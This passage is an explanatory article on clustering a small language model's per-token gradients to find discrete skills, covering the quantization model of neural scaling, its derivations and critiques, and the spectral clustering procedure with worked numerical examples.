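# Finding a language model's skills by clustering its gradients

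## Skills, circuits and the problem of finding them without a chosen task

Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) is a method for sorting a language model's predictions into groups that may share an internal mechanism. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, along with the conjecture that neural networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a neural network learns in training. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used variants of QDG to find thousands of behaviours in a small model automatically, then traced the internal parts involved in each.

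Most research of this kind starts from a behaviour that a person has chosen. To study how a model adds two numbers, for example, a researcher writes a few hundred addition prompts and looks for the parts of the network that the answers depend on. This approach misses behaviours that nobody has thought to study, and a model that predicts text of every kind has presumably learned a great many of them.

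A human label for a task may also not match the way the network divides up its work. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) took four standard tasks and wrote variants of each, changing the syntax, difficulty or subject matter. They located the components responsible for the model's behaviour on each variant, then checked whether those components also accounted for its behaviour on another variant of the same task. Out of 136 pairs of variants, the components carried over in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other, so the 7 are the clear cases of different mechanisms.

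Clustering gradients is an attempt to find skills without first choosing a task. The researcher starts with ordinary text, groups the model's predictions by some trace of the computation behind them, and only then asks what behaviour each group represents.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A document of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand prediction problems, each consisting of a token to predict and the text before it. Michaud and colleagues call each problem a sample, and QDG clusters these samples.

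A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, layer by layer for each input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

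The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Michaud and colleagues restricted their main experiment to samples with a loss below 0.1 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability above about 90%. Some results use bits instead. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so a loss of one bit corresponds to a probability of one half.

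The gradient of the loss on one sample is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. If the number is −2, raising the parameter by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.002. Training uses gradients to decide which way to move the parameters, while QDG uses them to group samples. Michaud and colleagues' intuition is that if the model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients may be nonzero and similar for the parameters inside that module, and close to zero for parameters unrelated to either prediction.

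To compare two gradients, the method looks at whether they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). In a model with only four parameters, for example, sample A might have gradient (3, 4, 0, 0), sample B (4, 3, 0, 0) and sample C (0, 0, 5, 1). The similarity of A and B is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of A and C is 0, so it would be natural to put A and B in one cluster and C in another.

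Real gradients are much messier than that, and Michaud and colleagues themselves call the proxy crude. For example, two samples with the same correct answer can have similar late-layer gradients partly because both depend on raising the probability of the same token, even if the model computed that token in different ways.

### The Pile and the Pythia models

The 2023 and 2024 experiments used the same small model and the same text, The Pile, a public training corpus that EleutherAI, an open research group, assembled from 22 sources. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give its size as 825 GiB, nearly all of it English. Filtered web pages make up about 18% of the weighted total, biomedical papers 14%, computer code nearly 8% and court opinions 6%, with smaller amounts of patents, film subtitles, chat logs and Enron emails. The skills that clustering finds should reflect this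 mixture, including conventions of source code and legal citation that would be useless to a model trained on children's stories.

Michaud and colleagues took their samples from the test split, a random 0.1% of the data that its makers kept separate from the training portion. Gao and colleagues warn that some documents may still have duplicates in both portions, so a confident prediction on test text could occasionally come from memorization.

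The model comes from Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained for research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens from one of two training sets. Models with the same training set received the data in the same order, so researchers can compare their sizes without differences in the data affecting the result.

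Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the smallest Pythia model, which they describe as having 19 million non-embedding parameters. This is the same model as the Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues worked on. According to the model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, it has 70,426,624 parameters in total, of which 18,915,328 are non-embedding parameters. The remaining 51.5 million are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. EleutherAI used to call the model "19M" but renamed the whole suite by total size in January 2023.

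(One qualification: EleutherAI trained each size on the original Pile and again on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and it also retrained the suite after an early release. The two descriptions therefore pick out the same size and architecture, but they do not guarantee the same parameter values.)

It is a very small network, with six layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Almost everything known about QDG clusters in natural text comes from models of about this size.

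### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is meant to account for some behaviour. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the paths along which one component influences another as edges, and look for a small part of the graph that accounts for the behaviour.

Researchers have studied induction heavily in this way. Induction means copying a continuation that appeared earlier in the same text. If a document mentions "Dr Okonkwo-Hale" on its first line and later reaches "Dr Okonkwo-", the model can predict "Hale" even if the name never appeared in its training data. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model predicts B. Induction is common in ordinary text, so it often comes up in work on clustering.

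The standard test of a circuit is ablation, in which the researcher overwrites the activations of some components with an uninformative value and runs the model again. Mean ablation uses each component's average activation over a dataset, and zero ablation uses zero. If a circuit accounts for the behaviour, the model should still perform well when the researcher ablates everything outside it.

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can test it. They could intervene on each component in turn and record the effect. Marks and colleagues give the example of the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". A component's indirect effect is how much this preference changes when researchers run the model on the singular input but replace that component's activation with the one from the plural input.

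This gets slow with tens of thousands of components, so researchers instead estimate the effects. These estimates are called attributions. The simplest method, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient of the output quantity with respect to an activation by the amount the activation would change. It covers every component with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. But it underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used a variant that takes more computation and averages gradients at ten points between the original and changed activations. Attribution uses gradients with respect to activations, whereas QDG clusters gradients with respect to parameters.

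What should count as a component? The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number in an activation vector, but individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things and are hard to interpret. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treated each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a much larger unknown set, and trained a dictionary to recover that set. The tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it rewrites an activation vector x as

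x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and most of the strengths are zero. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the part of the vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features, 64 times the number of entries in each 512-number vector. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and Marks and colleagues kept it in their circuits as an uninterpreted node.

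The score for a finished circuit is its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.2, the fully ablated one 0.2, and the circuit 2.6. The faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.2)/(3.2 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the circuit keeps 80% of the performance that the full model loses when everything is ablated. Faithfulness can be above 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model, or below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated one.

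On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In the conference version of the paper, Marks and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, a larger Google model, and needed about 500 nodes, compared with 50,000 neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the features because, as the researchers acknowledge, a single ε node can carry far more information than a single neuron.

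A circuit with a high faithfulness score may contain two separate mechanisms, and the score alone is not enough to tell. Rai and colleagues mixed addition in equal parts with an unrelated task, remembering which object a prompt had placed in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit built from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the specialised circuits on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60).

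### Three claims about a cluster

One of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues present consists of predictions that continue a numerical sequence. Concluding from this cluster that QDG has found the model's counting skill treats three claims of very different strength as one.

The weakest claim is that the cluster looks coherent, meaning that a person who reads the samples can say what they have in common. The evidence for this comes from reading them. Because people are good at spotting a theme in any small collection, the reader should ideally also compare the cluster with groupings made in other ways.

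A cluster's coherence does not establish that the model produces all of the predictions in it by the same internal computation. Marks and colleagues traced the circuit for a similar cluster that had looked like one mechanism and found several, with general features for "the next item in a sequence" working alongside narrower induction features that copy from earlier in the text. Showing that a cluster reflects one mechanism requires evidence from inside the model, and given the mixed-task result above, a single high faithfulness score is not enough. Rai and colleagues, who cluster attributions instead of parameter gradients, treat their own clusters only as hypotheses about mechanisms.

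The strongest claim is that the clusters are the quanta of the theory. Even if every cluster reflected a single mechanism, the clustering might have split one mechanism into five clusters, none of which would be a quantum. The theory also requires that quanta be indivisible, that a network has either learned each one or not, and that their frequencies of use follow a power law. In a power law with exponent −1, doubling the rank halves the count, so if the most common skill is used 1,000 times, the second is used 500 times, the tenth 100 times and the hundredth 10 times. Cluster sizes that fall off in this way would give some support to the theory as a whole, but they would not show whether any particular cluster reflects one mechanism.

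Michaud and colleagues write that the clusters provide examples of skills for later study but no mechanistic understanding. They also call it "likely unrealistic" to assume, as clustering does, that each prediction depends on only one quantum.

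## The hypothesis that networks learn discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, called quanta, to reconcile two observations about scale. A network's average loss L falls smoothly as the network gets larger or trains on more data, yet some individual abilities seem to appear abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. The smooth decline follows power laws known as scaling laws. For the number of parameters N, the law is L ∝ N^(−α_N), and a similar law with its own exponent holds for data. Under their hypothesis, the smooth curve averages over a very large number of small jumps, one for each skill the network acquires.

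The hypothesis has three parts:

- QH1: Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
- QH2: Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. An optimally trained network learns them in that order, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned.
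- QH3: The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

A quantum might be a fact or a procedure. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", for example, a model does better to learn addition, because there are far too many sums to memorise. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete packets. It is unrelated to what engineers call quantization, which is storing parameters at lower precision.

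QH2 simplifies the mathematics. With ten quanta, a network could be in any of 1,024 states, since each quantum is either present or absent. Under QH2, networks always learn the quanta in order, so only 11 states are possible, and the number of quanta learned, n, is enough to describe the network.

### From skill frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta from the most used (k = 1) downwards. QH3 then gives the share of samples that depend on quantum k:

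p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The constant α is positive and controls how quickly the frequencies fall. The denominator, ζ(α+1) = 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + …, makes the shares add up to 1.

The derivation needs two more assumptions. Each sample depends on only one quantum, and the average loss on those samples is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an expected loss of

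L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The second step uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. So a is a floor that the loss approaches as n grows, and the excess above the floor is proportional to the share of samples whose quantum the network still lacks. The area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α, approximates the sum over that tail:

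L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The excess loss is therefore a power law in n. Its exponent is α, one less than the exponent of the frequencies, because the loss is a sum over the whole tail.

If α = 1, for example, the most common quantum covers 61% of samples. A network with ten quanta is missing the required quantum for 5.8% of samples, and a network with twenty is missing it for 3.0%. Doubling the number of quanta roughly halves the excess loss, as the formula predicts.

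Holding a and b constant is convenient but not very realistic, so Michaud and colleagues also tried other choices. Suppose each quantum predicts one particular token, and a network without it gives that token a probability equal to its overall frequency. If learning the quantum multiplies this probability by a fixed factor, the excess loss is again proportional to n^(−α). If learning it reduces the loss on that token to zero, the formula has an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n, which they treat as a small correction.

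### Parameters and data

Researchers can't count quanta directly, so they need to relate n to quantities they can measure. For parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum uses the same number of parameters, C, and that only capacity limits how many quanta a network learns. A network with N parameters then learns about N/C quanta, so its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α), and α_N = α.

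For data, they assume that the network is large enough, that it makes repeated passes over a fixed training set, and that it learns a quantum once the set contains at least τ samples that depend on it. Among D training samples, about D·p_k depend on quantum k. The last quantum learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and so L(D) − a ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The data exponent is α_D = α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α_N because each quantum is rarer than the one before. With α = 1, the twentieth quantum is a quarter as common as the tenth, so a network needs four times as much data but only twice as many parameters to learn twenty quanta instead of ten.

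Large language models often see most of their data only once, and training time may then be the bottleneck. If the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent for steps, α_S, is also α/(α+1). Later work has challenged this assumption about the optimizer.

Marcus Hutter had already derived a version of the data argument in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which Michaud and colleagues call arguably the closest prior work. In his model, a network must learn a discrete set of features, and it learns each one as soon as it occurs once in the training set (τ = 1). If the features' frequencies follow a power law, so does the average error. Individual results vary a lot, however, because chance determines whether a rare feature appears. A threshold well above 1 reduces this variance. The 2023 paper also extended the argument to parameters and applied it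 to real networks.

### The Pythia exponent and the predicted slope

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues evaluated seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens from the test set of The Pile. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with exponent 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for other language models in 2020. The largest model did not follow this power law, and they left it out of the fit.

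With α = 0.083, doubling the number of quanta multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.083), or 0.944, a reduction of about 5.6%. Halving the excess loss requires 2^(1/0.083), or roughly 4,200, times as many quanta and parameters, and roughly 8,500 times as much data.

An exponent this small implies an extremely long tail of skills, so anyone trying to understand a model by listing its quanta would need a very long list. By the formula above, the most common quantum would account for about 8% of samples, the thousand most common for 46%, and the million most common for 70%.

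The same number yields a prediction that QDG can test. Taking logarithms of the formula for p_k gives

log p_k = −(α+1) log k + constant

so a plot of frequency against rank, with both axes logarithmic, should be a straight line with slope −(α+1) = −1.083. If QDG's clusters are quanta, their sizes should fall off at about this rate, which is why Michaud and colleagues went on to measure them.

The prediction's three decimal places overstate its precision. The Pythia fit assumes that the floor a is zero and so treats the whole mean loss as excess, although some uncertainty about the next word is surely irreducible. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a parameter exponent of 0.35 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, whose scaling law has separate terms for the floor and for data. An α of 0.35 would predict a slope of −1.35.

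The logarithmic correction also matters when α is this small. If a network has learned ten thousand quanta, a measured exponent of 0.083 would correspond to an α of about 0.14, and hence a slope near −1.14.

A slope in this region would also be weak evidence for quanta in particular. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so groups that only reflected which token comes next could have sizes that fall off at nearly the predicted rate.

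### How the loss on single tokens changes with model size

The average loss would look the same whether it came from many small jumps or from steady improvement everywhere. Michaud and colleagues therefore recorded each model's loss on every test token and compared the models token by token.

In the simplest version of the theory, every sample has a loss of either a or b, so a histogram of losses should have two peaks. The Pythia histograms have one large peak near zero, which grows with model size, and no second peak. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with a loss of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%. QDG looks for quanta in samples that the model already predicts confidently, which contribute very little to the mean loss that the scaling law describes.

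Michaud and colleagues then tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. For some tokens, the loss stays high until the model reaches a certain size, then drops sharply. For most, it falls at several sizes.

They interpret the difference with terms from genetics, where some traits, such as cystic fibrosis, depend on one gene and others on many. A sample is monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, so its loss should drop once, when a model becomes large enough to learn that quantum. A sample is polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction a little. Larger models learn those quanta one after another, so the loss falls in stages, and with enough quanta the decline looks smooth. Samples can also fall between these extremes, and the per-token curves suggest that most natural text is closer to polygenic.

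As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, this interpretation assumes QH1 and QH2. It can also fit almost any curve, since an abrupt drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual decline to many. The per-token study is therefore an illustration of the hypothesis and at most a weak test of it.

Polygenic samples have little effect on the scaling law. Suppose the effects of quanta on a sample add up, and each quantum reduces the loss by the same average amount on the samples where it helps. The excess loss is then still proportional to the summed frequencies of the missing quanta, and it still falls as n^(−α). A good fit to the power law is therefore no evidence that samples are monogenic.

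Clustering is much more sensitive to the problem. QDG puts each sample in exactly one cluster, so the clusters can correspond to quanta only if each sample depends on just one quantum. If samples that use only quantum 1 have gradient (1, 0) and samples that use only quantum 2 have gradient (0, 1), a sample that uses both equally might have gradient (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of the other two. The algorithm has to assign it to one of their clusters arbitrarily or create a third cluster for the combination. With 400 quanta there are 79,800 possible pairs, so if each combination got its own cluster, most clusters would soon represent combinations rather than single quanta.

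Michaud and colleagues restricted QDG to confident predictions partly to avoid this problem. They suspected that samples with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic, but they call this an intuition and did not test it.

### Objections and concessions

The most basic objection is that learning may be gradual. Michaud and colleagues say that probably their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that a smooth underlying process could be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps that blur together. They respond mainly with an example from a synthetic task with known skills, where abrupt learning of individual skills added up to a smooth curve. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, but not whether natural text has that structure.

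The abrupt per-token drops may be noise, although they look like better evidence. Each model size had only one training run, and two runs of the same size can differ on a particular token by chance. If chance produced a sharp drop on one token in 10,000, there would be about a thousand such drops among 10 million tokens. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility and propose training several models of each size from different random starting points. If the average over those models still dropped sharply, the drop would be less likely to be noise.

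Even a real jump in performance may have gradual causes. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work in which an ability composed of several smoothly improving skills appears suddenly, because their success rates multiply. For example, a model completes a ten-step task 0.1% of the time if each step is 50% reliable, and 35% of the time if each is 90% reliable. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks gradually learned internal features while their performance was still poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A skill may therefore have parts that the network learned over some time, even if the loss drops sharply.

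These examples also cast doubt on the theory's assumption that quanta are independent and that only frequency determines the order in which they are learned. A network can hardly learn long multiplication before it can multiply single digits, however often long multiplication comes up. Michaud and colleagues concede that it may make more sense to arrange quanta in a hierarchy of dependencies. A network could then learn a rare but fundamental skill early and a common but complicated one late, which would break the simple link between rank, frequency and loss.

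In the theory, parameters and data separately limit the number of quanta a network learns. A network with room for 1,000 quanta and enough data for 500 learns 500, and making it larger doesn't help. The paper also concedes that in practice larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, so some extra size can make up for missing data. It adds that scaling may change what networks learn altogether instead of adding more quanta to a fixed list.

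### Refinements and rival explanations

Some later work keeps the idea of separate skills but revises the account of how networks learn them. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu, Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues first trained a small network on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and progress on it sped up sharply just as the network finished learning the more common one. They call this the Domino effect.

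Their explanation is that skills compete for the optimizer's updates. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the network learns a rare skill slowly, but from the start. A sign-based optimizer moves every parameter by the same amount, and the most frequent skill determines whether nearly all of them move up or down. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes and the next skill sets the direction. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves somewhere in between.

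They describe the competition with an equation in which u_i is the unlearned fraction of skill i:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

Here η is an effective learning rate, and N_0 stands for updates that benefit no skill. If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and N_0 is zero, the first skill initially gets 90% of the updates. By the time the network has learned 99% of the first skill, it has also learned 40% of the second, which now gets 87% of the updates. Skills therefore remain distinct in this model, but a network can have learned part of one. Partial learning contradicts the all-or-nothing clause of QH1, except in the limiting case where each skill is vastly more common than the next.

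In that limiting case, learning n skills takes time proportional to n, and the exponent for training steps equals the exponent for parameters. The 2023 theory predicts a lower exponent for steps. The Chinchilla results give the two predictions something to disagree about. DeepMind's original fit had exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which is closer to the 0.25 that the quanta formula predicts than to equality. But Liu and colleagues point to a later reanalysis of the same data that found 0.34 and 0.37, which fits equality much better. (Pythia's own training curves are no help to either prediction. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents for steps of between 0.037 and 0.06, where the quanta formula gives 0.077 and equality 0.083.)

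*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the discrete quanta and the power law but proposes a new formula, in which network size and the amount of unique text jointly determine how many quanta a model learns. Under this formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available, and repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills. The paper notes that the original derivations do not single out one joint formula. This work suggests that the quanta model is useful for reasoning about training, but it adds no evidence that skills are discrete, because the derivation assumes they are.

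Other theories derive scaling laws from the statistics of language without using the idea of skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from a power law in frequencies, as QH3 does, but for words. It derives a power law for how vocabulary grows with the length of a text, then one for how the text's entropy, a measure of its information content, grows. It then derives neural scaling laws from the entropy law and limits on data, parameters and compute.

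*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The formula has no free parameters, and the paper reports a close match for models trained on two datasets, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The quanta theory, by contrast, takes α from a measured scaling curve and predicts only how the exponents relate to one another. Neither of these theories rules out discrete skills, but they weaken the argument that a power law in the loss is a reason to believe in them.

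Superposition provides the sharpest contrast. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Liu and colleagues trained a toy network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list, adjusting how much superposition it used. With little superposition, the network kept roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the others, so its loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features. This reproduces the quanta formula, including the requirement that frequencies follow a power law.

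With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. When many feature directions share m dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m, and the resulting error is proportional to the square of the overlap, 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halved the loss. This held whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly, although the loss fell faster when a power law was very steep. In this regime, widening the network improves its representation of all features at once instead of adding new ones.

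Liu and colleagues argue that real language models are in this second regime. In four model families, including Pythia, the overlaps between different tokens' output vectors shrink roughly as 1/m. Across models of about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size falls as m^(−0.91), close to the predicted m^(−1). If interference is the main cause of this decline, the scaling exponent is not evidence of how often a model uses each skill, and the argument for a slope of −1.083 lacks its starting premise.

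However, Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features in their analysis, and their toy network has no transformer layers. They think skills are learned mainly in those layers, and they did not solve the toy model rigorously. Much of a language model's smooth improvement could come from activation vectors with more dimensions, even if the model learns particular skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a numbered list, one at a time.

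## How clustering gradients works and what it costs

To run QDG, a researcher computes a gradient for each of several thousand predictions, measures how similar every pair of gradients is, and groups the predictions with a standard clustering algorithm. Michaud and colleagues used 10,000 confidently predicted samples and set the number of clusters to 400, so the average cluster has 25 samples. The procedure has few steps, but the gradients are large, and it is unclear what two samples with similar gradients have in common.

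### From samples to clusters

In ordinary training, the optimizer needs only the sum of many gradients, and one backward pass through a 1,000-token document gives that sum for all the predictions in it. QDG needs the individual gradient of each prediction, so the researcher runs a separate backward pass on the loss for each sampled token.

Michaud and colleagues join the gradients for the attention and MLP parameters into one long vector, g. They leave out the embedding and unembedding tables, which are at the model's input and output, because these tables are very large and their gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. The embedding gradient is nonzero only in the rows for tokens that occur in the context, so two samples could look similar just because they contain the same words. The largest row of the unembedding gradient belongs to the correct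 token, so two samples could also look similar just because they have the same answer.

They also leave out the layer-norm parameters, which rescale and shift activations before each attention and MLP part and again at the end. In toy experiments, the gradients for these parameters seemed to contain less information about clusters. Pythia-70M has only 13,312 of them, but the gradients for the final layer norm could be misleading. Raising its gain makes the model more confident in its existing predictions, which lowers the loss on every sample in the experiment, so all the samples share part of that gradient.

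About 18.9 million numbers per sample remain. The next step is to divide each gradient by its length, which gives ĝ = g/|g|. The dot product of two normalised gradients is their cosine similarity:

C_ij = ĝ_i · ĝ_j

Without this step, samples with large gradients would dominate the comparison. The same problem arises in training-data attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how individual training examples affected a model's predictions. In *GraSS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note that the simplest attribution scores often pick out error messages, ASCII codes and repetitive text because these have unusually large gradients.

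Spectral clustering, the algorithm that QDG uses to form the groups, needs similarities that are never negative. Both Michaud and colleagues and Marks and colleagues therefore convert cosines into angular similarities, which run from 0 to 1:

Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij)/π

The arccosine is the angle between the two gradients in radians. Gradients that point the same way have an affinity of 1, perpendicular ones 0.5, and opposite ones 0. The affinity Ĉ_ij is also the probability that both gradients fall on the same side of a randomly oriented plane through the origin.

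Spectral clustering treats the samples as the nodes of a graph and the affinities as the strengths of the links between them. The aim is to cut the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. There are far too many possible cuts to try them all, so the algorithm finds an approximate answer in three steps:

1. Add up each row of the affinity matrix to get the sample's total affinity, d_i, then divide every entry Ĉ_ij by √(d_i d_j). This stops a sample that is moderately similar to everything from having too much influence.
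2. Find the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix M. An eigenvector is a list v of one number per sample for which Mv = λv, and the leading ones have the largest eigenvalues λ. They tend to give similar numbers to strongly linked samples.
3. For k clusters, take the k leading eigenvectors and use each sample's k numbers as its coordinates. Then run k-means, which places k centres, assigns every sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the assignments settle.

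The researcher has to choose k. Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear in advance which value to use, and they tried many when they measured cluster sizes. Marks and colleagues applied spectral clustering to activations and attributions, and chose the k that gave the most clusters containing more than one context.

### A worked example with four samples

Suppose samples 1 and 2 have gradients with a cosine of 0.9, samples 3 and 4 likewise, and every cosine between the pairs is 0. The angle for a cosine of 0.9 is 0.451 radians, so the affinity is 1 − 0.451/π = 0.856. The affinity matrix is:

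| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.856 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2.856, so step 1 simply divides the whole matrix by 2.856. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are then:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue (1 + 0.856 − 0.5 − 0.5)/2.856 = 0.30
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue (1 − 0.856)/2.856 = 0.05

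The leading eigenvector has the same value for every sample, so it does not distinguish between them. The second is positive for samples 1 and 2 and negative for samples 3 and 4. If the researcher asks for two clusters, these two eigenvectors supply the coordinates. Samples 1 and 2 are both at (1, 1) and samples 3 and 4 are both at (1, −1), so k-means separates the pairs.

With angular similarity, unrelated samples still have an affinity of 0.5, more than half that of a closely related pair, so every sample has a fairly strong link to nearly every other. If the algorithm used the cosines themselves, the second eigenvalue would be 1 instead of 0.30, as it is for a graph made of two parts with no links between them.

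In a large experiment, most of a sample's affinity comes from unrelated samples. With 10,000 samples in 400 equal clusters and the same cosines as above, each sample has a total affinity of about 22 with its own cluster and about 4,990 with all the others. The row totals are therefore almost equal, which also makes step 1 nearly pointless.

A perfectly even background does little harm because it affects only the leading eigenvector. In the 10,000-sample example, the eigenvalues that separate clusters are only 0.0018, but still about 60 times the eigenvalues for differences within a cluster. Real cosines between unrelated samples, however, scatter around zero. A cluster of 25 contains only 300 of the roughly 50 million pairs, so this scatter makes small clusters the hardest to recover.

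### Do similar gradients mean similar mechanisms?

A neuron with a ReLU activation function outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are then zero too. Hu and colleagues point out that this makes the gradient of a single example sparse, and that this sparsity pattern disappears when researchers average gradients over a batch. If two predictions depend on separate sets of neurons, their MLP gradients should therefore overlap very little.

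A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in a parameter, not how much the parameter contributed to the output. Suppose a model computes w₁x + w₂x, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0. The whole output comes from w₁, but both weights have the same gradient. Parameters can also have gradients close to zero even when the output depends on them. For example, an attention head may put nearly all its weight on one earlier token, and the prediction may depend entirely on that token being selected. A small change in the parameters that determine where the head attends would hardly alter the selection.

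Two samples can have opposite gradients for a component they share. Suppose a component chooses between "is" and "are" by comparing a signal with a threshold. Raising the threshold helps on samples where "is" is correct and hurts on samples where "are" is correct. The two kinds of sample therefore have gradients of opposite sign for that threshold, which pushes their affinity below 0.5, the value for unrelated samples.

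The chain rule shows more exactly what the cosine measures. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. Hu and colleagues write the gradient for W as a sum over the positions in the text, where each position contributes δxᵀ. Here δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y at that position. If only one position matters, the cosine between two samples' gradients for this layer is a product:

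cos(g, g′) = cos(δ, δ′) × cos(x, x′)

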